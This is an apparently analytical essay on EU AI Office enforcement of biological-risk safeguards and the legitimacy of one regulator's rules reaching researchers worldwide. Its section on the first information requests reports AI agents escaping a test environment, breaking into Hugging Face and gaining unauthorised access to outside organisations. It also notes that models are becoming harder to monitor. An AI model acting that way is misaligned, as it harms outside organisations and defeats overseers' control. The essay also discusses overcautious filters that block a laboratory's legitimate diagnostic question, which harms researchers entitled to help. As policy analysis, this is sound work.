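Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for mitigation of a systemic risk if such an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore needs evidence about the model to demand better biological safeguards, and can't do so merely because it finds a company's tier too lenient. The consortium is supposed to help collect that evidence for biology.

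Under Article 93, the AI Office can also open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting any measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. A company might promise to restrict any model above a certain level of uplift to vetted users. That promise would bind only that company, but the next one to enter a dialogue would probably hear about it. Because so few companies provide the largest models, three or four such decisions could in effect set a European threshold.

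A court ruling would provide the firmest definition. A provider could challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges might then have to decide what "significantly" means. But such a case can also end on a procedural point without settling the scientific question, as the dispute over Ron Fouchier's export licence did.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit responsible for evaluating models. They have to cover cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation as well as CBRN. In July 2026, EU Careers (2026) advertised for four kinds of specialist to reinforce supervision and enforcement, including technologists to join the scientific and technical teams. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the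 EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The CBRN consortium makes up for some of the staff shortage, but outside contractors can't decide whether to open a case, and somebody inside the AI Office has to know enough biology to question their results.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information". Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but the AI Office now assumed that providers had used the time to prepare. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and mitigate that risk.

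Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. That is well above the number of signatories, so the AI Office must also have written to companies that had declined the Code or never considered it. Mätzler mentions other sources of information that the Office had opened, namely tools for complaints and whistleblowers, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and the appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

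The best-known questions concern two incidents from the summer. During tests, OpenAI agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. In October Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent them formal requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

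In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

None of these public steps has been about biology. The Commission has not announced an evaluation of a model's biological capabilities, an objection to a company's CBRN tier, or a request for stronger biological safeguards. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that the argument earlier in 2026 over access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was also about cyberattacks. The confidential answers may well cover biology, because the Article 55 questions went to companies that must assess CBRN risk. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted in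 July, the Commission also named CBRN incidents among the systemic risks covered by the new powers. But there is no public sign that anyone has had to change a biological threshold as a result.

Cybersecurity understandably came first, because incidents had already happened, they had identifiable victims, and officials could ask concrete questions about them. Biological misuse might give no comparable warning before a disaster, so an AI Office that waits for incidents will reach biology last, although Article 92 lets it investigate without one. The Commission has at least been willing to mention its strongest measures. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

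The summer's incidents have also exposed doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted. If a court decides that the Act's duties begin only when a model goes on the market, the AI Office would have little authority over a company's unreleased models. Those are often the most capable, and during testing they may have few or none of the biological safeguards that customers' versions have. Measure 4.2 of the Code does cover development, but signatories accept that duty voluntarily.

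### Enforcing the companies' own definitions

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) argues that better access to the laboratories won't be enough. The AI Office "is enforcing against definitions it has little power over", and those definitions are hard to compare. The Code names the steps at which a provider must disclose information, but largely lets the provider decide what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification. Many seemingly technical decisions are judgements about which mistakes are worse.

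Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that the report doesn't identify it as a choice of values. This choice could greatly affect the result of a biological test. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 virology questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if the evaluator leaves them out. The model would exceed a 50% threshold under the first and third methods, but not the second. The Code's rule that testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards reduces the problem, but such a version doesn't always exist.

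She proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. Providers could decide as they liked at each point, but they would have to disclose their decision and the principle behind it. The AI Office could then see which companies were outliers. For biology, the list might include who the imagined attacker is, which baseline the tests use, how to count refusals, and how wide to make the safety margin.

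Her description fits biological risk well. OpenAI's main biological threshold is older than the Code, the tiers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published set no numerical threshold for uplift, and in its first requests for information the AI Office asked companies to account for systems they had designed themselves. Her claim that the AI Office has little power is less convincing. It can write guidance, run its own evaluations and make commitments binding, and it has hired people to draft thresholds. It has not yet used those powers in biology, but more staff and a finished set of tests could change that.

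Disclosure also leaves Companies A and B free to treat the same model differently, even if both fill in the taxonomy honestly. Her proposal accepts this limit deliberately. She thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. The Virology Capabilities Test gives her some support, since a public model had passed the expert average by the time anyone could have written that average into a rule. A standard format for results, as GovAI recommends, seems a better first step than disclosure alone or a permanent cut-off. It would let the AI Office compare companies now and move a threshold later without losing the earlier results.

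Others want the AI Office to rely less on what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain observe that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories. The AI Office has invited specialists to sign up for a workshop on embedded evaluations. An embedded evaluator could see a company choose its baseline or discard a test, which a finished report might not mention, but would still need a standard for judging those choices.

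The Commission has already shown one way to supply such a standard, for another part of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. A similar report on Appendix 1.4 could specify which attackers a provider must consider, which baseline it should use and what evidence would count as a significant effect. The report would not bind a court, but it would be the first account of those terms not written by the companies themselves.

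## Whether a regional regulator should set the line for every user

The AI Office belongs to a union of 27 countries, but the companies it supervises have users in far more. So far it has had little visible effect on biological safeguards outside Europe. But if it eventually makes a company change a threshold, the change will probably affect researchers and patients who have never dealt with the EU.

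Whether the European rule should spread worldwide depends partly on what it would replace. Bradford leaves the question open, but argues that the spread of a stricter rule makes the world worse off if other countries already have the right rules, and may be an improvement if their rules are too permissive or weakly enforced. Most countries have no rule about what a model may explain in biology, so the European rule would mainly replace the companies' own policies.

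Writers on the Brussels effect have mostly discussed data protection, competition and product safety. This section extends their reasoning to biology, so the arguments it gives to defenders and critics of the EU are hypothetical rather than published views.

### Outbreaks and the weakest safeguard

A defender of the EU setting the line for every user could argue that because an outbreak can cross borders, Europeans have an interest in the safeguards that users in Brazil or Canada get. Bradford discusses similar spillovers in other fields, where China's emissions undermine the EU's climate policy and a cartel can offset European fines with profits from countries that tolerate price-fixing. In such cases, she expects the EU to seek other governments' cooperation as well as rely on its market.

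Contagion is a reason for a rule that covers every capable model, so it is a weaker argument for the Code, which doesn't cover them all. An attacker needs only one model with poor safeguards. If nine of ten equally capable models refuse dangerous requests, everyone's safety still depends largely on the tenth. A European rule might then hinder researchers who use the nine while an attacker downloads the tenth.

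Safeguards on only some models still give governments time to improve vaccines and disease surveillance if the unprotected models are less capable or harder to use. How much time depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The risk of contagion does not justify EU limits on what people on other continents may ask about toxins or chemicals, whose effects are mostly local.

### Companies, regulators and treaties

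AI companies already set the line for users everywhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published biological thresholds before the Code existed, and no electorate chose the people who wrote them. A public authority, by contrast, has to act under published law and defend its decisions in court. The British MPs who want government to decide which AI risks are acceptable rely on much the same reasoning. Bradford also records the view that EU rules may strengthen American democracy by protecting consumers in a system that overrepresents business.

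Chatham House considers the drafting of the Code transparent and inclusive, and thinks other governments could learn from it. But it reports complaints that American technology companies had privileged access, and that the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required kept others out. These barriers would be worse for a small laboratory abroad than for a campaign group in Brussels. Chatham House wants the AI Office and the Code's architects to publish an account of how they handled such problems, including lobbying and the choice between open and closed meetings.

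More seriously, the EU has left much of the decision to the companies. GovAI notes that they keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. A company that follows a threshold it wrote itself can gain official approval without giving up much control. This is a good argument for a stronger AI Office, but it also means that public authority has yet to deliver most of its advantages.

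The EU's own advisers want that stronger role. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group call for more capacity to evaluate AI "independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them" and for Europe to reduce its strategic dependencies. Indonesia's health ministry could object to depending on the EU for the same reason.

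Another argument for acting alone is that a treaty could take years. Bradford points out that every government has to consent and then ratify, and that even governments that want a common standard may disagree about which one. She cites the failure of the Doha trade talks and the difficulty of negotiating a climate treaty. She adds that even a completed treaty can be hard to enforce. The EU can start with the institutions it has, and a delay of several years could span several generations of AI models.

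The Biological Weapons Convention shows that nearly every state can agree on a principle in this field. But it has no inspectorate, which tends to support Bradford's point about enforcement. A critic could also say that unilateral rules reduce the pressure to negotiate. Bradford suggests they might increase it, because the United States may prefer helping to write an international standard to having no say in a European one. The United States has shown little sign of that preference in AI. Urgency is a good reason to act before a treaty exists, but the EU should still consult people who would have had a voice in the negotiations.

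### The charge of regulatory imperialism

*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls the spread of European digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses access to its market to press poorer countries into adopting laws they had no part in writing, and that EU lawmakers know their laws will have effects abroad but give those effects little thought.

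Kenya is one of its main examples. In 2019 Kenya adopted a data protection law that borrowed heavily from the GDPR, although the African Union already had a convention on the subject. The EU supported the bill and later presented it as a model. According to ITIF, however, Kenya has never received an adequacy decision, the Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough to receive it freely from the EU. A Cato Institute review of Bradford's book also uses the phrase "regulatory imperialism" and calls the Brussels effect an affront to democracy.

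Bradford rejects the label, arguing that the EU's influence abroad arose largely by accident as it built its single market. The EU doesn't force foreign companies to sell there, though she concedes that many would prefer a different rule and comply because losing the market would cost more. She places the effect between cooperation and coercion. Some foreigners also welcome it. Governments with few resources can in effect outsource regulation to the EU, as competition agencies in developing countries do when they benefit from its merger investigations.

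The claim that the Brussels Effect is accidental has become harder to defend. Bradford herself said in 2021 that it had become a useful foreign-policy instrument for the Commission and that EU institutions were increasingly aware of it. The Code's chairs hoped their chapter would be a starting point for global standards, so nobody can call its effects abroad unforeseen. A researcher who loses access to a useful tool has the same complaint whether or not the EU intended those effects.

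ITIF's evidence also applies poorly to the Code, because the AI Act offers governments no reward like an adequacy decision for copying its rules. Some of the economic evidence is weak even for data protection. ITIF cites an estimate that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018. These problems don't weaken the democratic objection, because it doesn't depend on the size of the economic loss.

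### Who should have a say

That objection rests on political theory's all-affected principle, which holds roughly that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. A different principle holds that everyone bound by a law should have a say in it. The AI Act binds the provider of a model, so a foreign laboratory that uses the model has a claim under the all-affected principle but not under the other.

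Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that, under this principle, the ideal electorate for nearly every decision would be the whole world. If only the people whom a decision actually affects may vote, nobody can identify the voters until after the decision. For example, if the AI Office had to choose between a strict filter and a loose one, the strict filter would hinder foreign laboratories, while the loose one would expose the public to more risk. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, and he counts outcomes of options that were never on the agenda, since the agenda could have contained almost anything.

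He accepts that this is impractical and instead suggests a body of international law under which people could receive compensation for the effects of other countries' decisions. That law would be hard to apply when a model refuses to answer a question, because a laboratory could rarely prove what it would have achieved with the answer.

A model released in California could contribute to an outbreak in Europe. On the principle that people have a claim to influence decisions that could affect them, Europeans have a claim to influence the release, but so do Kenyans and Indonesians. By this principle, the decision should not be left to Brussels alone, nor to a company in San Francisco or the American government.

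Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but thinks it defeats the principle's purpose. Theorists wanted the principle to set the boundaries of an electorate, and Goodin's version sets none. It also gives no guidance about second-best arrangements. If the whole world can't vote on a question, it doesn't follow that the next largest available group should decide. A defender of the EU therefore can't claim that 27 countries are at least closer to the ideal than one.

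Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. If a decision seriously affects a thousand people, and a million others can vote on it, the million can outvote the thousand. Goodin replies that people with no interest at stake would vote randomly and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic, since people also vote from prejudice or mistaken beliefs about their interests. A worldwide vote on virology filters could go badly for the few regions where a particular disease is common, even if every country took part.

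These criticisms are strong against a literal world electorate but much weaker against modest versions of the principle, one of which Lagerspetz thinks may be defensible. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote. They might speak at a hearing, or the law might require officials to review how a decision affects them. A theorist can also treat an affected group's lack of influence as a warning sign to investigate. The EU could meet such demands without letting foreigners vote in European elections.

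### Whose costs count

The EU has no general duty under the AI Act to weigh the interests of people elsewhere. The Act's legal basis is Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concern data protection and the internal market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*. Samwald and colleagues likewise list the functioning of that market first among the Code's objectives. Sayssa (2025), in *Systemic risk*, notes that the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the Union market.

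The EU's court has interpreted the same phrase similarly in the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. According to the DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, the court directed assessors to consider a risk's scale and its impact on a significant part of the Union's population. The AI Act has its own definition, so the ruling is only an analogy, but it suggests that European judges would look first at effects in Europe.

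An invented example shows how the choice of whom to count can change a regulator's decision. Suppose that allowing a model to give one kind of answer would help laboratories save 200 lives a year through faster diagnosis, 4 of them in the EU. Suppose it would also add a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would kill a million people, 100,000 of them in the EU. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year worldwide, including 10 in the EU. A regulator counting everyone would allow the answer, because the 200 lives saved exceed the 100 expected deaths, but one counting only people in the EU would block it, because 10 expected deaths exceed the 4 lives saved. They disagree because the EU would suffer 10% of the harm but receive only 2% of the benefit.

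A defender of the EU could reply that research abroad also protects Europeans. If foreign laboratories used the answer to stop outbreaks before they spread, and so saved 7 more European lives a year, the European benefit would rise to 11 lives a year and even the second regulator would allow the answer. This is a good reason for the AI Office to value foreign disease surveillance, but it applies only to research that benefits Europe. It would not help a laboratory working on a disease that rarely spreads beyond its region.

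With the same figures, a regulator that gave extra weight to catastrophes might block the answer even after counting the effects on everyone. Bradford says that the EU is more willing than the United States to intervene when a risk is uncertain and hard to quantify, and the Code's recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* makes the general point that consumers around the world bear the costs of strict European standards. In biology, strict standards could do the most harm in regions with many neglected diseases and few specialists to ask instead of a model.

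Poorer countries could suffer most in a pandemic, since many have fewer hospital beds and less access to vaccines, so they may also favour precaution. The Code doesn't require any particular refusal, and its recital (f) asks providers not to reduce useful biomedical capabilities unduly. We don't know whether providers achieve this outside the EU, because the published refusal rates cover all users together. Separate figures for biologists in each region would help settle this dispute more than further argument about principles.

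The last objection is that a small circle of people supplies much of the expertise. SecureBio writes tests for both the EU and the US government, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote GovAI's 2022 forecast that European AI rules would spread, was later a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups. Such overlap is not improper in a field with so few specialists, but they may share blind spots. For example, they might overlook that a laboratory without a senior virologist may ask questions that look like a beginner's, and many of these tests treat beginners as potential attackers.

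The group has a legitimate reason to stay small, since some test questions could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to all of its work. Scientists from other regions could review the scenarios and identify harmless questions that filters often block, without seeing the most sensitive material.

### A laboratory and a refused question

Suppose a small public laboratory in Uganda is studying a virus that circulates locally, and its diagnostic test misses some infected patients. The staff ask an American company's model which differences between the local strain and the reference strain might explain this. A filter blocks the question because someone who wanted a virus to escape detection could ask something similar. The company built the filter under its own safety policy and later extended it to more topics while preparing its report to the AI Office.

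The company decided to block the question from a laboratory in Uganda. It chose the filter, the topics and the sensitivity, and no official in Brussels saw the conversation. But the EU gave it a reason to be cautious, since the Code requires appropriate safeguards and the AI Office can question a provider whose safeguards seem weak. Nobody is likely to question the company for refusing the laboratory. If the laboratory complains, the company can accurately cite its European obligations, and the AI Office can just as accurately reply that the Code never required this refusal.

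Only the company can correct the mistake quickly, by exempting the laboratory from the filter or adjusting the filter for everyone. Under the AI Office's main powers, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model, but it has no evident power to make the provider answer a question. It could, however, issue guidance asking signatories to measure wrongful refusals. The Ugandan government could regulate the service within Uganda, but the company could leave that market at little cost, which it could hardly do in Europe.

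In the summer of 2026 the Commission opened three channels for complaints and reports about the AI Act, which PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes. The laboratory would find little help in any of them:

- Individuals and organisations can use the general form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. It excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers.
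- The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) does cover those articles, but only for providers that have built an AI system on someone else's model. A laboratory that simply uses a chatbot doesn't qualify.
- The whistleblower tool takes reports of violations from people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system).

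The laboratory might qualify for the second channel if it had built its own diagnostic assistant on the model. It would still have to allege an infringement, and Article 55 does not prohibit providers from refusing too many requests. Its best argument might be that the company had told it too little about the model's limits, because the channel also covers the information that providers owe to developers who build on their models. If that complaint succeeded, the laboratory would get better documentation but still no answer about the virus.

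There is also an indirect route. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* reproduces the Act's rule that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a national market surveillance authority. Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, that authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a model provider. This route has no explicit residence requirement, but it again depends on an infringement. The EU courts are no easier to use, because they review acts of EU institutions, and a refusal by an American company's software is not one.

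A laboratory in Lyon would face nearly all the same obstacles. The Act gives no researcher a right to a useful answer. But the French researchers can vote in European elections, ask their member of the European Parliament to raise the problem, and work with national officials who deal regularly with the AI Office. The Ugandan researchers have no comparable way to change the rules, so the democratic objection rests on a real difference between the two laboratories.

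### Comparing the remedies

Five changes could improve the Ugandan laboratory's position. The ratings below are judgements based on this case, because nobody has tested these changes on biological filters.

| Remedy | Accuracy of the line | Accountability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tiers | Modest gain, if outside biologists find mistakes | High, because outsiders can compare companies | Good if the text stays general |
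| Consultation of non-EU scientists | High for diseases that are rare in Europe | Moderate, because they have a voice but no vote | Good if they don't see the most sensitive tests |
| Appeal route for researchers | Highest for individual mistakes | High if someone outside the company can review a refusal | Depends on checks of identity and laboratory practice |
| Recognition of equivalent foreign rules | High where the foreign regulator knows local needs | Higher to local users, but the Commission judges equivalence | Depends on how strict that judgement is |
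| Regional variants | Possibly high, if providers adapt them to local diseases | Moderate if local authorities choose them, low otherwise | Poor for infectious agents |

Published tiers would be the easiest to introduce, because several companies already publish theirs. The laboratory still wouldn't have an answer to its question, but it could more easily argue that the company had set its filter more strictly than its own policy required. For that, the company would also need to publish a general version of the list of refused topics it gives the AI Office.

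Consultation would correct mistakes before they reached users. The AI Office could ask public-health laboratories in several regions for ordinary questions that models wrongly refuse to answer, then have providers test their filters on those questions. Crum observes that the experts who develop AI codes of practice are bound to draw on experience outside the EU. A formal consultation would make that influence less dependent on personal contacts.

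Recognition would let a provider follow another country's rules on biological hazards for users there, if the Commission considered those rules as safe as the Code. The EU already recognises other countries' data protection rules through adequacy decisions. Of the 16 that ITIF counted in January 2026, only those for Argentina and Uruguay concerned countries in the Global South, and Japan had to accept supplementary rules to get its own. ITIF also cites a study that found digital trade rose by up to 14% among countries with such decisions. But recognition helps only countries with a law to recognise, so it could bring a Korean laboratory some advantage long before a Ugandan one.

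Filters that vary by region would respect local choices most directly, but for contagious pathogens, the weakest filter in any country would put everyone at risk. A provider could achieve much of the same benefit more safely by basing access on the laboratory and its work, whatever country it is in.

An appeal route is therefore the most useful remedy for this case. The company would have to give a reason for the refusal, let a qualified person reconsider it, and reply quickly enough to matter during an outbreak. EU law sets a precedent by requiring online platforms to handle complaints from users whose posts they remove, although a mistaken decision about a virus could do far more damage. An outside panel could review disputed cases and publish statistics on them without revealing the questions.

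Deciding whom to trust is the difficult part. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, recommends requiring biosafety certificates or assurances for managed access to models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. This requirement would reduce accidents as well as deliberate misuse. But GovAI also lists under-resourced laboratories among the "gray zone" users who work at the margins of standard safety procedures, often with good intentions. If a certificate is expensive or only a Western institution can issue it, the Ugandan laboratory will probably fail the check. A national public-health institute or a regional health agency could vouch for the laboratory instead, and the EU or the companies could pay for the training and inspections it needs to qualify.
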